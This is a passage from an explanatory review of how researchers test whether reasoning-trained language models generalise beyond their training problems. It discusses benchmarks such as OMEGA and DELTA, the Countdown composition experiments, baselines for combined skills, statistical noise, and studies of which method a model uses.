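DELTA, by Sun, Cao and colleagues, tests the same three kinds of generalisation in programming instead of mathematics. Most of OMEGA's answers are single numbers, and a model with access to Python could compute many of them, such as the rank of a matrix, with a few lines of code. In DELTA, the program itself is the answer. The suite also includes the Manufactoria puzzles, whose notation was new to the models.

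Partial credit is easy to give when the answer is a program, because researchers can reward the share of test cases that it passes. An attempt that passes seven tests out of ten earns 0.7, and one that passes two earns 0.2. Both studies used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem many times (64 in OMEGA, 16 in DELTA) and training reinforces the attempts that earned more reward than the others. If every attempt earns zero, the model learns nothing from that problem. Partial credit can therefore let the model learn from problems that it never solves completely.

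Partial credit can also reward an incorrect program. A Manufactoria factory that rejects every tape will pass every test where rejection is correct. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore used partial credit only in an early phase of training on problems the model could not yet solve, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed all the tests. Their benchmark scores count only full passes.

The generalisation tests use another part of DELTA, called BouncingSim. The prompt describes a polygonal ball inside a polygonal box, and the model has to write a function that returns the ball's position at any given time. The physics engine Box2D supplies the correct positions. Small errors can grow with every bounce, so the researchers first simulate each scene with two different time steps and discard it if the results differ by more than 15 pixels. The default tolerance for the model's program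 is 50 pixels.

BouncingSim has six families of scenes, each with one complication: a spinning ball, a rotating box, a moving box, gravity, several boxes or several balls. Each family has five levels, from Basic to Extreme.

| Kind of generalisation | Training scenes | OOD test scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | One family at Basic level | The same family at higher levels |
| Compositional | Spinning balls and rotating boxes, separately, at Basic level | A spinning ball in a rotating box, at Basic level |
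| Transformative | One family at Basic level | Scenes arranged so that the ball's path repeats exactly |

The exploratory split changes several things at once. In the gravity family, between Basic and Extreme, the box shrinks by a third and goes from 3–4 sides to 8–10, the ball's speed rises from 200–400 to 1,000–1,200 metres per second, and gravity becomes tilted. The ball hits a wall roughly five times as often. If a program fails at a higher level, the score alone doesn't show which change caused the failure.

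DELTA's compositional split is better controlled than OMEGA's because the combined scenes stay at Basic level, but it tests a different kind of combination. A program for rotating boxes has code that computes where the walls are at a given moment, and a program for spinning balls has code that does the same for the ball's corners. The model can join these two pieces of code, although it must still handle collisions between two turning objects. Sun, Cao and colleagues call this structural composition and contrast it with the strategic composition that mathematics problems need. A model could therefore score high on DELTA's compositional split and low on OMEGA's.

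The transformative split is the least convincing. Sun, Cao and colleagues construct a repeating path by sending a ball back and forth between two n-sided polygons, one inside the other, that rotate together. The path repeats if the polygons turn by a multiple of 360/n degrees during each flight, so that the ball always meets a wall head-on. A solver who notices the repetition can skip whole cycles and calculate only the last one. But these scenes obey the same physics as the rest, so a correct general simulator would handle them too. Under OMEGA's rule, they would count as transformative only if ordinary simulation became too slow or inaccurate, for example because the question was about a very late time.

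### Simpler splits

Sets like these take a lot of work and judgement, and many researchers use simpler splits between easy problems, hard problems and types of task left out of training. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 problem generators that can be used to build such splits, each with a program that checks answers. It separates parameters that control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph, from structural ones, such as the type of constraint, and stylistic ones, such as variable names. Testers can therefore change the wording without changing the difficulty, or the reverse.

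Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used these generators to compare styles of worked solution as training data. In one experiment, they trained models on easy versions of three tasks (converting numbers between bases, counting legs and rotating matrices). They removed duplicate questions and held out a fifth of the easy problems for the in-distribution test. The out-of-distribution test combined harder versions of the same tasks with two new tasks, counting letters and counting primes.

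The harder versions test exploratory generalisation, but the new tasks don't fit any of the three kinds. Counting primes requires a way to recognise a prime, which none of the training tasks teaches, so a model may fail because it lacks that skill or succeed because it learned it in pretraining. Prasad and colleagues also merge all the out-of-distribution results into one geometric mean. Scores of 60% and 10% have a geometric mean of about 24.5%, the same as two scores of 24.5%. The mean is good enough for ranking training methods, which was their aim, but it hides the difference between extending a method and transferring to a new task.

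Splitting by task type causes a similar problem in tests of agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. ALFWorld's official test set contains new tasks but no new types of task, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.1% on it. They therefore trained agents on the easier groups of tasks and tested them on the harder groups. For example, an agent trained to clean objects might have to heat one. This is a tougher test, but difficulty and type of task change together, so a drop in success could come from either.

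A test suite can vary one thing at a time. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict patterns in the Game of Life, where a fixed rule decides which cells of a grid live or die at each step. One test used familiar starting patterns but required the networks to predict 1, 2, 3 or 10 steps further than in training, which isolates exploratory generalisation. Another test used new starting patterns.

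Shakhvalieva and colleagues also built an arithmetic task in which the network sees some numbers and a result and must fill in the operators. Every test problem used a combination of digits absent from training. They scored problems with results in the training range of 0 to 101 separately from those with results between 102 and 201. With eight numbers, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 ways to choose the operators in both ranges, so the problems with larger results are out-of-distribution but don't require a longer search.

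Difficulty can also be set on a continuous scale. Each generator in *Reasoning Core* (2026) has a single difficulty setting, which controls quantities such as the length of a plan or the number of variables. When a quantity has to be a whole number, the generator rounds up or down at random, so a value of 4.3 would become 4 about 70% of the time and 5 otherwise. This allows difficulty to be raised gradually during training. For a clean split, however, testers would have to sort the problems by the values the generator actually used, since a training set made at 4.3 would contain some problems of size 5.

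### A small suite about grid paths

Counting paths in a grid is a simple enough task to show how a test suite is built and where it can go wrong. Each step moves one cell right or up. A path from (0,0) to (3,3) takes three steps right and three steps up in some order, so there are C(6, 3) = 20 paths. There are 2 ways to reach (1,1) and 6 ways to continue from it to (3,3), so blocking that cell removes 2 × 6 = 12 paths and leaves 8.

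Suppose the model trains on grids of this size. Blocking exactly one cell gives only 14 different problems, since the start and end must stay open. To produce 1,000 training problems, the template has to block several cells at a time, which allows up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The ID test then uses combinations absent from training.

The out-of-distribution test for **exploratory** generalisation uses larger grids than those in training. For example, there are 252 paths from (0,0) to (5,5) if no cell is blocked. The model can use the same method as in training, but has to apply it over more steps.

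**Compositional.** The model is trained separately on counting paths and on finding remainders after division by 3. In the test, each cell (x, y) is labelled x × y, and the model must find how many paths from (0,0) to (3,3) have labels that add up to a multiple of 3. The answer is 10 of the 20. An integrated solution keeps three counts for every cell, one for each remainder that a path's running total can have on arrival. Merely chaining the two skills, by counting the paths and then dividing 20 by 3, gives an irrelevant remainder of 2.

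However, this grid has only 20 paths, so the model could list them all and check each total, which only repeats the two practised skills. A larger grid would prevent this but would also make the problem harder. The suite should therefore include ordinary path-counting problems on the larger grid, to show whether the model fails because it must combine the skills or because the grid is larger.

**Transformative, perhaps.** The model has to count the paths from (0,0) to (15,15) with (7,7) blocked. Listing them is out of the question, but subtraction works as before:

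C(30, 15) − C(14, 7) × C(16, 8) = 155,117,520 − 44,169,840 = 110,947,680.

For a model that learned to count by listing paths, this requires a new method. But there is another way to solve the training problems, which is to write in each cell the number of paths that reach it. A path can enter a cell only from the left or from below, so each number is the sum of those two neighbours, and a blocked cell gets a 0. For the small grid with (1,1) blocked, the table looks like this:

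| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| y = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| y = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| y = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same procedure solves the large grid with 224 additions, which is tedious but involves no new idea. The problem is therefore exploratory for a model that fills in tables, and transformative only for a model trained to list paths.

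OMEGA's grid setting has this flaw. The test problem is a 10×10 grid with a wall across cells (2,0) to (2,8), which leaves a single gap at the top. The solver is meant to notice that paths differ only in the height at which they move from the first column to the second, so there are 10 paths. Filling in a table gives the same answer without this insight, and carefully listing the paths would also work because there are so few.

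OMEGA's reinforcement learning does not control whether a model learns to list the paths or to count them with a table. To make the large grid a proper transformative test, the builders would have to train the model on worked solutions that list the paths, then check its reasoning traces to confirm that it lists them too. They could also choose a problem that neither method can solve. For example, if (1,1) is blocked and the endpoint is left as (n, n), no single list or table covers every n, but subtracting the paths through (1,1) from the total gives C(2n, n) − 2C(2n − 2, n − 1), which is 8 for n = 3.

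## What does a correct answer on such a test show?

A model that correctly counts the paths through a large grid may have found the subtraction method or just filled in a table, and its score is the same either way. Scores on the other kinds of test can also be misread. A model may pass a compositional test only because it can handle longer problems, or fail it because it is slightly unreliable at each part. Testers can check for most of these misreadings if they plan the right comparison in advance.

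### Combining skills or taking more steps

Composed problems are usually longer than the training problems, so a low score on them may be due to length alone. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the number puzzle Countdown to separate the effect of length from the effect of combining skills. The player must reach a target by combining a few given numbers with the four arithmetic operations, using each number once. For example, given 4, 3, 2 and 2, the player can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

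Replacing the numbers in a solution with letters gives its pattern, here A × B × C + D. Each pattern corresponds to a tree in which every operation joins two smaller expressions. Park and colleagues count (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) as the same pattern, which leaves 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. A puzzle with more numbers than those in training tests whether the model generalises to longer problems. To test whether it generalises to new combinations of operations, a puzzle can keep a familiar size but require a pattern withheld from training.

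Existing Countdown datasets were too lopsided for this. The usual way of generating puzzles can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, and 18 of the 114 patterns never appeared in 10,000 puzzles from one dataset. Park and colleagues therefore chose a pattern first and then looked for numbers to fit it, collecting up to 4,000 puzzles per pattern. They applied reinforcement learning to three sizes of Qwen2.5, using puzzles with three and four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did as follows:

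| Numbers in the puzzle | Pass@32 before training | Pass@32 after training | Average accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (trained) | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (trained) | 0% | 93% | 82% |
| 5 (not trained) | 2% | 68% | 36% |
| 6 (not trained) | 1% | 41% | 10% |

The model could often solve larger puzzles, though not reliably. To test whether it could combine operations in new patterns, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it after one operation. They sampled 1,024 answers to each test puzzle before and after training. On the ten puzzles built from A/B + C, the model used that pattern correctly in 127 of 10,240 answers before training and 5,631 after. For A/B + C/D, the count rose from 24 to 7,159. For (A/B + C)/D, it rose only from 0 to 21, although some of those puzzles may have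 other solutions.

Length can't explain these gains, because the puzzles were no longer than the training ones. But the new combinations were only slightly new. Before training, the model occasionally wrote A/B + C, mostly on puzzles where it didn't apply, so training mainly taught it when to use the pattern. The training data also included A/B − C, which differs by one sign.

The shape of the tree mattered too. In a balanced four-number pattern, such as (A + B)/(C + D), the last operation joins two pairs. In a left-heavy pattern, such as (A/B − C)/D, the three-number part comes first, and in a right-heavy one, such as A/(B − C/D), it comes second. The models learned balanced patterns first and right-heavy ones last. The table gives the share of a pattern's uses that were correct after training:

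| Last operation and shape | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Division, balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

Park and colleagues attribute the trouble with right-heavy patterns to the order of writing. A model that writes A/(B − C/D) from left to right must commit to dividing A before writing the harder expression that follows. To test this, they trained the 3B model to write div(A, sub(B, div(C, D))), where the operation comes first whatever the shape. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared, while balanced patterns stayed easiest. This fits the explanation, but the 3B model's final gap was only one or two points in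 ordinary notation, and the evidence that right-heavy patterns are especially difficult comes mostly from the smallest model.

They also conclude that structure, rather than length, determines how hard a puzzle is. That seems too strong, since average accuracy fell from 82% to 36% to 10% as the puzzles grew. Larger puzzles have deeper trees as well as more numbers, so these averages can't separate the effect of structure from that of length. The study does establish that testers should compare new combinations with trained combinations of the same size.

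### How often should two skills succeed together?

Suppose a model succeeds at skill A 90% of the time and at skill B 80% of the time. If the successes are independent, it should get both right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. A score of 72% on problems that need both skills is lower than either separate score, but only a score below 72% could be evidence that the model has trouble combining them.

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,200 pairs of school arithmetic problems, where the answer to the first problem becomes a number in the second. Most of the models, which are now several generations old, scored below the baseline, the product of their accuracies on the two problems separately. Not all of the shortfall came from passing an answer along. Several models did worse on the first problem simply because a second one followed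 it in the prompt.

A model's successes on the two parts of a composed problem are not independent if the test tends to pair hard parts with hard parts. The successes then coincide more often, which raises the expected score. With success rates of 90% and 80% on the separate parts, the model could solve both parts 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the overlap. A score below 70% would show that the model does worse on at least one part inside the composed problem than on that part alone. With success rates of 50% on each part, the expected score under independence is 25%, but the possible range is 0% to 50%, so a shortfall is much harder to interpret.

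The success rate on a part can also change with the prompt around it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tried to make the parts independent by pairing problems from different branches of mathematics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave such pairs to four DeepSeek models and recorded how often at least one attempt at the second problem was correct. The average was 36.2% when the prompt left out the first problem and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer, which was irrelevant to the second. The prompts also had different instructions, which may explain the gain, but either way the success rate changed even though the problems came from unrelated subjects.

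If each of N steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pᴺ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that at p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps. Real errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Clustering makes flawless runs slightly more common than they would be with independent errors, because the errors fall in fewer runs. If those two rates held throughout, about 53% of 20-step runs would be flawless, compared with 51% for independent errors at the same overall rate. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can exceed pᴺ by much more.

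The product is also only a rough guide for problems that integrate two skills instead of chaining them, such as OMEGA's polynomial problem, because a model's success rates on the practised routines are weak evidence of how often it should be expected to adapt them.

Some researchers compare results problem by problem instead of multiplying averages. Each problem in the benchmark *AgentCoMa* (2025) needs one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. Models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases but the whole problem in only 51%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) counts only the compositions whose parts a model has solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, from early 2025, failed 18% of these, and an older model without step-by-step reasoning failed 49%.

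Testing only compositions whose parts the model has already solved separately accounts for overlapping difficulty, but one correct answer to a part doesn't prove that the model solves it reliably. A model that solves each part 90% of the time will fail 19% of two-part compositions even if it combines skills perfectly. A better baseline is to sample each part several times, multiply the two success rates for each problem, and then average over the problems.

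### New method or harder problem?

A model that fails to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 may not have found the substitution it needs, or may have found it and then made an algebra mistake. Low scores on transformative problems are therefore weak evidence that a model can't find new methods, unless testers also include equally difficult problems that the practised method can solve. If the model solves those but fails the transformative ones, the need for a new method is the more likely cause.

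It is hard to decide when two problems are equally hard. Zhang, Sun and colleagues define a problem's complexity as the number of elementary steps in its shortest correct solution, but concede that this is generally impractical to compute. Failure rates are easy to measure, but they depend on the solver. One reasonable choice is to pick familiar problems that the base model, before training, solves as often as the problems that need a new method. This doesn't work if the model solves none of either kind, because a problem slightly too hard for it and one far too hard both score zero. Testers would then need many more attempts, or a stronger model, to rank the problems by difficulty.

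The difficulty of a problem also depends on the method used to solve it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) give a model a function's code and an output, and ask for inputs that produce that output. If only one string of n digits is right, a model that guesses has 10ⁿ candidates to try, while one that works backwards through a simple function needs only about n short calculations.

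The form of training can even reverse the difficulty ranking. When Park and colleagues trained a model on written Countdown solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, it did best on right-heavy four-number patterns and worst on balanced ones. This was a single run, and the model never became reliable at most of these patterns, but the result suggests that difficulty ratings from one model may not apply to another.

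Testers do not need to rank the problems if they train a second copy of the model on problems that require the new method and test it on others it has not seen. If this copy also fails, either the problems are too hard for the model or the training was inadequate, and testers cannot tell from the first copy's failure whether it can switch methods.

The Countdown study contains a similar comparison for combined skills. The 1.5B model averaged 82% on four-number puzzles after training on every pattern, and 68% when the researchers withheld a random half of the patterns. If its accuracy on the trained half stayed at 82%, its accuracy on the withheld half was about 54%, so it did much worse on patterns it hadn't trained on but still solved more than half of those puzzles.

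### Finding out which method the model used

Even on a well-matched test, a model can solve some problems with the old method instead of the new one the test is meant to require. This happened with the one apparent gain that Sun, Hu and colleagues found on transformative problems. Researchers therefore classify the model's reasoning traces by method.

Sometimes a simple rule is enough to identify which method a model used. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers written as arbitrary symbols. A problem lists several operations and asks for either the result or an unknown starting number. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on two styles of solution: forward, which applies the operations in order, and backward, which undoes them starting from the last. Forward solutions contain phrases such as "Apply Step 1" and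 backward ones "Undo Step 2", so a program can tell them apart. This let the researchers separate wrong answers where the model chose an unsuitable method from those where it chose well but made a mistake, a distinction that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

Classifying free-form reasoning requires a more flexible classifier, usually a second language model. Pang and Wang had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort traces by whether the model derived most digits of its answer from equations or guessed whole strings and checked them. Traces often mix methods, so Pang and Wang set rules for borderline cases. For example, a trace that guesses one digit and calculates the rest counts as derivation, while a trace that sets up equations and then ignores them counts as guessing. The classifier labelled failed attempts as well as successful ones, since counting only successes would have overstated how often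 the model used the more successful method.

Pang and Wang checked 100 random traces by hand and agreed with the classifier on 96. With a sample of that size, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. That agreement is good enough for their main comparison, in which one model used derivation in 48% of traces and another in 91%, but not to support a difference of a few points. Overall agreement can also mislead when one method dominates. If 90% of the traces were derivations, a classifier that labelled every trace a derivation would match the human labels 90% of the time. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for each method, and for the out-of-distribution problems in particular.

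An accurate label still describes only what the model wrote. One of Zhao and colleagues' small models, for instance, got every answer right while writing the wrong steps. Pang and Wang found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activations just before it began to reason to predict, better than chance, which method the trace would use. The choice was at least partly settled before the model had written any analysis of the problem, so the reasons in the trace can't fully explain it.

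The trace matters less on some tasks because the answer, such as a Countdown expression or a program, has a visible structure. Even then, the answer doesn't show whether the model planned it or found it by trial and error.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

In OMEGA's greatest-common-divisor template, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. With 100 test problems, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

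√(0.06 × 0.94/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The gain of 4 points is about one standard error, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3.5 to +11.5 points. The result is compatible with a large improvement, no improvement or a small decline.

A test large enough to detect such a gain would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720

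problems for each of the two scores. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it if the gain is real. Since a template can generate as many problems as the testers like, the main cost is running the model.

This calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems. When both models answer the same problems, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each problem, which removes much of the noise from the choice of problems. Even with this method, the gain from 6% to 10% could still be due to chance. With one answer per problem, the model at best gained four problems and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way 12.5% of the time.

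Averaging over several sampled answers per problem also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. For a 164-problem programming benchmark, it estimates the standard error of a comparison at about 4 points with one answer per problem and 1 to 2 points with averaging. Sun, Hu and colleagues averaged their scores over the last five evaluations of each training run, so the noise from random answers is probably smaller than the simple formula implies.

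Looking at many results makes chance findings more likely. If training had no effect on any of OMEGA's 14 compositional and transformative settings, and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" change would be 51%. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the results of nine models on a popular knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Rankings of commercial models may also depend on the harness, the software around the model during a test.

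Adding test problems can't remove the variation between training runs. Repeating the same training with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model, and measuring how different takes more than one run. For the 7B Countdown model, accuracy on right-heavy division averaged 80% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

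## Do models trained on easy problems solve harder ones of the same type?

Models trained on easy problems often improve on harder ones of the same type, but the improvement shrinks as the problems get harder. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on levels 1 and 2 of OMEGA's templates and tested it on level 3. On puzzles about who lives in which house, the model scored about 30% before training. Training added 61 percentage points on puzzles of the trained sizes and 53 points on larger ones. On geometry problems, the model scored below 15% before training and gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at level 3. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised for maths, gained an average of 51 points at the trained levels and 24 at level 3. Both models scored 0% on level-3 problems about distributing letters among boxes.

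### Why the gains shrink

Accuracy plateaued most clearly on the greatest-common-divisor template. Training on levels 1 and 2 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%, and the rise from 6% to 10% on level 3 may have been due to chance. Training on levels 1 to 4 also left accuracy on level 5 at 3%. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning alone may not be able to teach a model to do more than it already could.

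Some of this plateau would appear even if the model applied its method just as reliably to larger numbers. The standard method, Euclid's algorithm, repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and replaces the larger with the remainder. The number of divisions grows in proportion to the number of digits, so 27-digit numbers (level 5) need about 1.5 times as many as 18-digit numbers (level 3). If a model solves 10% of the 18-digit problems and makes errors at the same rate per division at both levels, it should solve 0.1^1.5, or about 3%, of the 27-digit problems.

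This explanation fits the result of the wider training less well, because practice on longer numbers should have lowered the error rate. The model may have succeeded too rarely on levels 3 and 4 to learn much from them. The test was also too small to detect a modest gain, since 3% of 100 problems is three correct answers.

Sun, Cao and colleagues found a steep decline when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write bouncing-ball simulators. The training set contained 1,000 Basic scenes from each of DELTA's six families. The model made almost no progress for about 200 training steps, then its success rate on these scenes jumped to about 70%. The trained model's scores depended on the family of scenes:

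| Level | Scenes solved after training |
| --- | --- |
| Basic (trained) | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |

The same laws of physics apply at every level, so a model that had learned to write a correct simulator should also do well on Hard scenes. Many programs that passed at Basic level were probably only approximately right. A program might, for example, check for collisions only at fixed intervals. A slow ball would be barely past the wall when the program detected the collision, but a fast ball could be well past it, and the error would grow with each bounce until it exceeded the 50 pixels allowed.

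Such a decline can also occur without training on easy scenes. GPT-5, which had no training on DELTA's scenes, fell from about 80% on Basic scenes with several balls to about 10% on Medium ones. It solved only about 30% of Basic scenes with several boxes, fewer than the much smaller model solved after training.

### When a model stops using its method

A model can also fail on harder problems because it stops using the method it learned. Pang and Wang observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find several inputs for which a function outputs a given string of digits.

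One of the functions replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, and compares the last digit with the first. Suppose the target output is 1120. The final 0 means that the first and last digits of the input are equal. If both are 5, the second digit must be 4 or 6 and the third must be 3 or 7. The second and third must also differ by 1, which leaves 5435 and 5675. Pang and Wang count this reasoning as derivation, as opposed to guessing whole strings. Only 16 of the 10,000 four-digit strings produce 1120, so a random guess has a 1 in 625 chance of being right.

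The 18 training functions were all many-to-one, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. Each training problem asked for two inputs and had a target of four to six digits. The ID test kept these settings but used six new functions. There were four OOD tests:

- **More answers:** the prompt asks for three to six inputs.
- **Longer outputs:** the target has six to ten digits.
- **Both:** the target is longer and the prompt asks for more inputs.
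- **Length change:** the function's output is one digit longer or shorter than its input.

After training, the model scored about 90% on the in-distribution test and used derivation in 85% of its attempts. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was that the prompt asked for more answers. On the other three tests, it used derivation in fewer than half of its attempts, and its accuracy fell to 6% on the length-change test. In most of its failures, the model listed guesses until it ran out of tokens.

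The 6% score overstates how badly the model does on problems that are merely harder. None of the training functions changed the length of a string, so the length-change test also involves a new kind of function. The switch to guessing on longer outputs is better evidence of a failure to extend the method, because only the number of digits changed.

### Why one-to-one functions help

Pang and Wang trained another copy of the model on an equal mix of many-to-one and one-to-one functions. A one-to-one function has exactly one input for each output. One example reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. To undo it, the model subtracts 1 from every digit and reverses the result.

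The new mix barely changed the in-distribution score, but on the length-change test, the share of attempts that used derivation rose from 48% to 92%, and accuracy rose from 6% to 25%. Over three runs with different random seeds and training samples, accuracy on this test averaged 5.3% without one-to-one functions and 21.7% with them.

This probably happens because guessing rarely works on one-to-one problems. Only one four-digit string is right, compared with 16 for the target 1120, so in nearly all the successful attempts that training reinforces, the model derived the answer. The result is surprising at first because one-to-one problems have a single answer and so look less like the test problems.

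Pang and Wang express this in terms of information. Finding one of S solutions among N candidates takes log₂(N/S) bits, which is about 9.3 bits for the target 1120 and 13.3 bits for a one-to-one function on four digits. A wrong guess rules out one string, whereas noticing that the first and last digits must be equal rules out 9,000 of the 10,000. They also prove that each token receives credit, on average, in proportion to

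p(after the token) − p(before the token),

where p is the model's chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. This holds even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Steps that rule out many candidates therefore tend to earn more credit than single guesses.

The formula applies to any task with a pass-or-fail reward, so it does not explain why the model derives answers for short outputs but guesses for long ones. The experiments are more persuasive. Pang and Wang tried two other ways to reduce the reward from guessing. They cut the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and added conditions on the digits of the answer. With both changes, the model derived answers more often, although accuracy improved only on some tests. Adding more many-to-one functions did not help, so the variety of functions does not account for the effect.

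The model trained on the mixture improved partly because it used the right method more often, but its derivations were also more accurate. The original model used derivation 48% of the time and scored 6% on the length-change test. Even if all its correct answers came from derivation, at most 6/48, or about 13%, of its derivations were correct. The model trained on the mixture used derivation 92% of the time but scored only 25%. Even if it was right every time it guessed, which was the other 8% of the time, at least (25 − 8)/92, or about 18%, of its derivations were correct.

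Practice at carrying out the method matters too. When Pang and Wang trained a model on three one-to-one problems for every many-to-one problem, it used derivation even more than the model trained on the equal mix but was less accurate. In a sample of out-of-distribution problems on which the models disagreed, it made execution errors on 33%, compared with 24% for the equal-mix model. In one failure, it set up the right equations, solved the first few and then wrote down a wrong answer without finishing.

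These results come from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was neither too hard nor too easy for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the in-distribution test after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps. The switch to guessing may therefore not occur in stronger models. The switch also depends on the functions, since the drops on longer outputs and on requests for more answers were smaller with a second, easier set.

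### Writing down the position after every move

Supervised fine-tuning gives researchers more direct control over how a model solves a problem, because they can write the method into the training examples. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, taught models to find a route across a grid to a treasure without stepping into a lake. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on 1,000 maps, from 3×3 to 6×6 cells, and tested it on maps up to 10×10.

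A larger map is not always harder, because the start may be close to the treasure. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore added a test in which the start and treasure were at least six rows or six columns apart, compared with at most five in training. The table shows results for models that received each map as a list of coordinates.

| Worked solutions in training | Trained map sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant treasure |
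| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only the list of moves | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| A sentence or two explaining each move | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Updated coordinates after each move | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Explanation and updated coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| The steps of A* search | 98% | 89% | 74% |

All five models did well on maps of the trained sizes, but only those that wrote down coordinates reliably reached distant treasures. Once a model has written down its current position, choosing the next move is a small problem much like those in training. Without the coordinates, it has to work out its position from all the moves so far, which gets harder as the route gets longer. Yang and colleagues' arithmetic transformer had a similar advantage when it read only the current subproblem.

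The number of example routes per map also mattered. A map often has several shortest routes, but the models in the table saw only one solution for each map, apart from the A* model, whose examples show the search itself. When Neuhaus and colleagues used all the shortest routes to train the model that combined explanations with coordinates, its accuracy on distant treasures rose from 83% to 91%. The same change raised its accuracy on 10×10 maps from 55% to 85% when it was trained on small maps placed inside 10×10 grids. The training maps were unchanged, so a model can generalise better without seeing harder problems.

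Despite these good scores, the A* model failed on most maps when the researchers tested it on routes with many turns, which were rare in training. On maps of the trained sizes, it solved 46% of those that required at least five turns and 10% of those that required eight. On larger maps, it solved 11% and 1%. A* itself is a standard search procedure that keeps a list of cells to explore and records how it reached each one. It finds a route on any map that has one, however winding. The model had learned to write solutions in the form of A*, but could not carry out the procedure reliably on unfamiliar kinds of map.

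Fine-tuning on another 1,000 maps whose shortest routes needed moves in all four directions raised the A* model's accuracy on larger maps of this kind from 17% to 55%. Scores by map size alone would not have shown the model's difficulty with winding routes, because a map can be out-of-distribution in the shape of its route as well as in its size.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested three small models from the Qwen3.5 family, released in 2026. Without any training on the task, the 2-billion-parameter model solved 98% of the small maps and 78% of the larger maps with a distant treasure. Fine-tuning on explanations and coordinates reduced its score on these larger maps to 50%, while fine-tuning on A* examples instead raised it to 83%. Narrow training can therefore damage a model's existing ability to generalise. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only 47% of the small maps before fine-tuning,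 so size alone does not predict how well a model will do without training on the task.

### Leading models in early 2025

Researchers have also tested leading models on problems of increasing difficulty without further training. These tests show how performance changes with difficulty, but not the difficulty at which problems become out-of-distribution.

Sun, Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on 100 OMEGA problems per difficulty level. Accuracy was near the maximum at the lowest level and fell towards zero as difficulty rose. On letter-distribution problems, sampling 32 answers instead of one helped at moderate levels, but the models still solved no problems at level 6.

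One level-6 problem asks how many ways there are to put 14 letters of five kinds into five boxes. Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote a program that solves it in about 1,000 steps. Allowing 20 tokens per step, they estimate that a model would need about 21,000 tokens, well within the token limits of all four models. The 20-token figure is a guess, and a model must also work out how to organise the count. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that the models failed on this template because they ran out of tokens.

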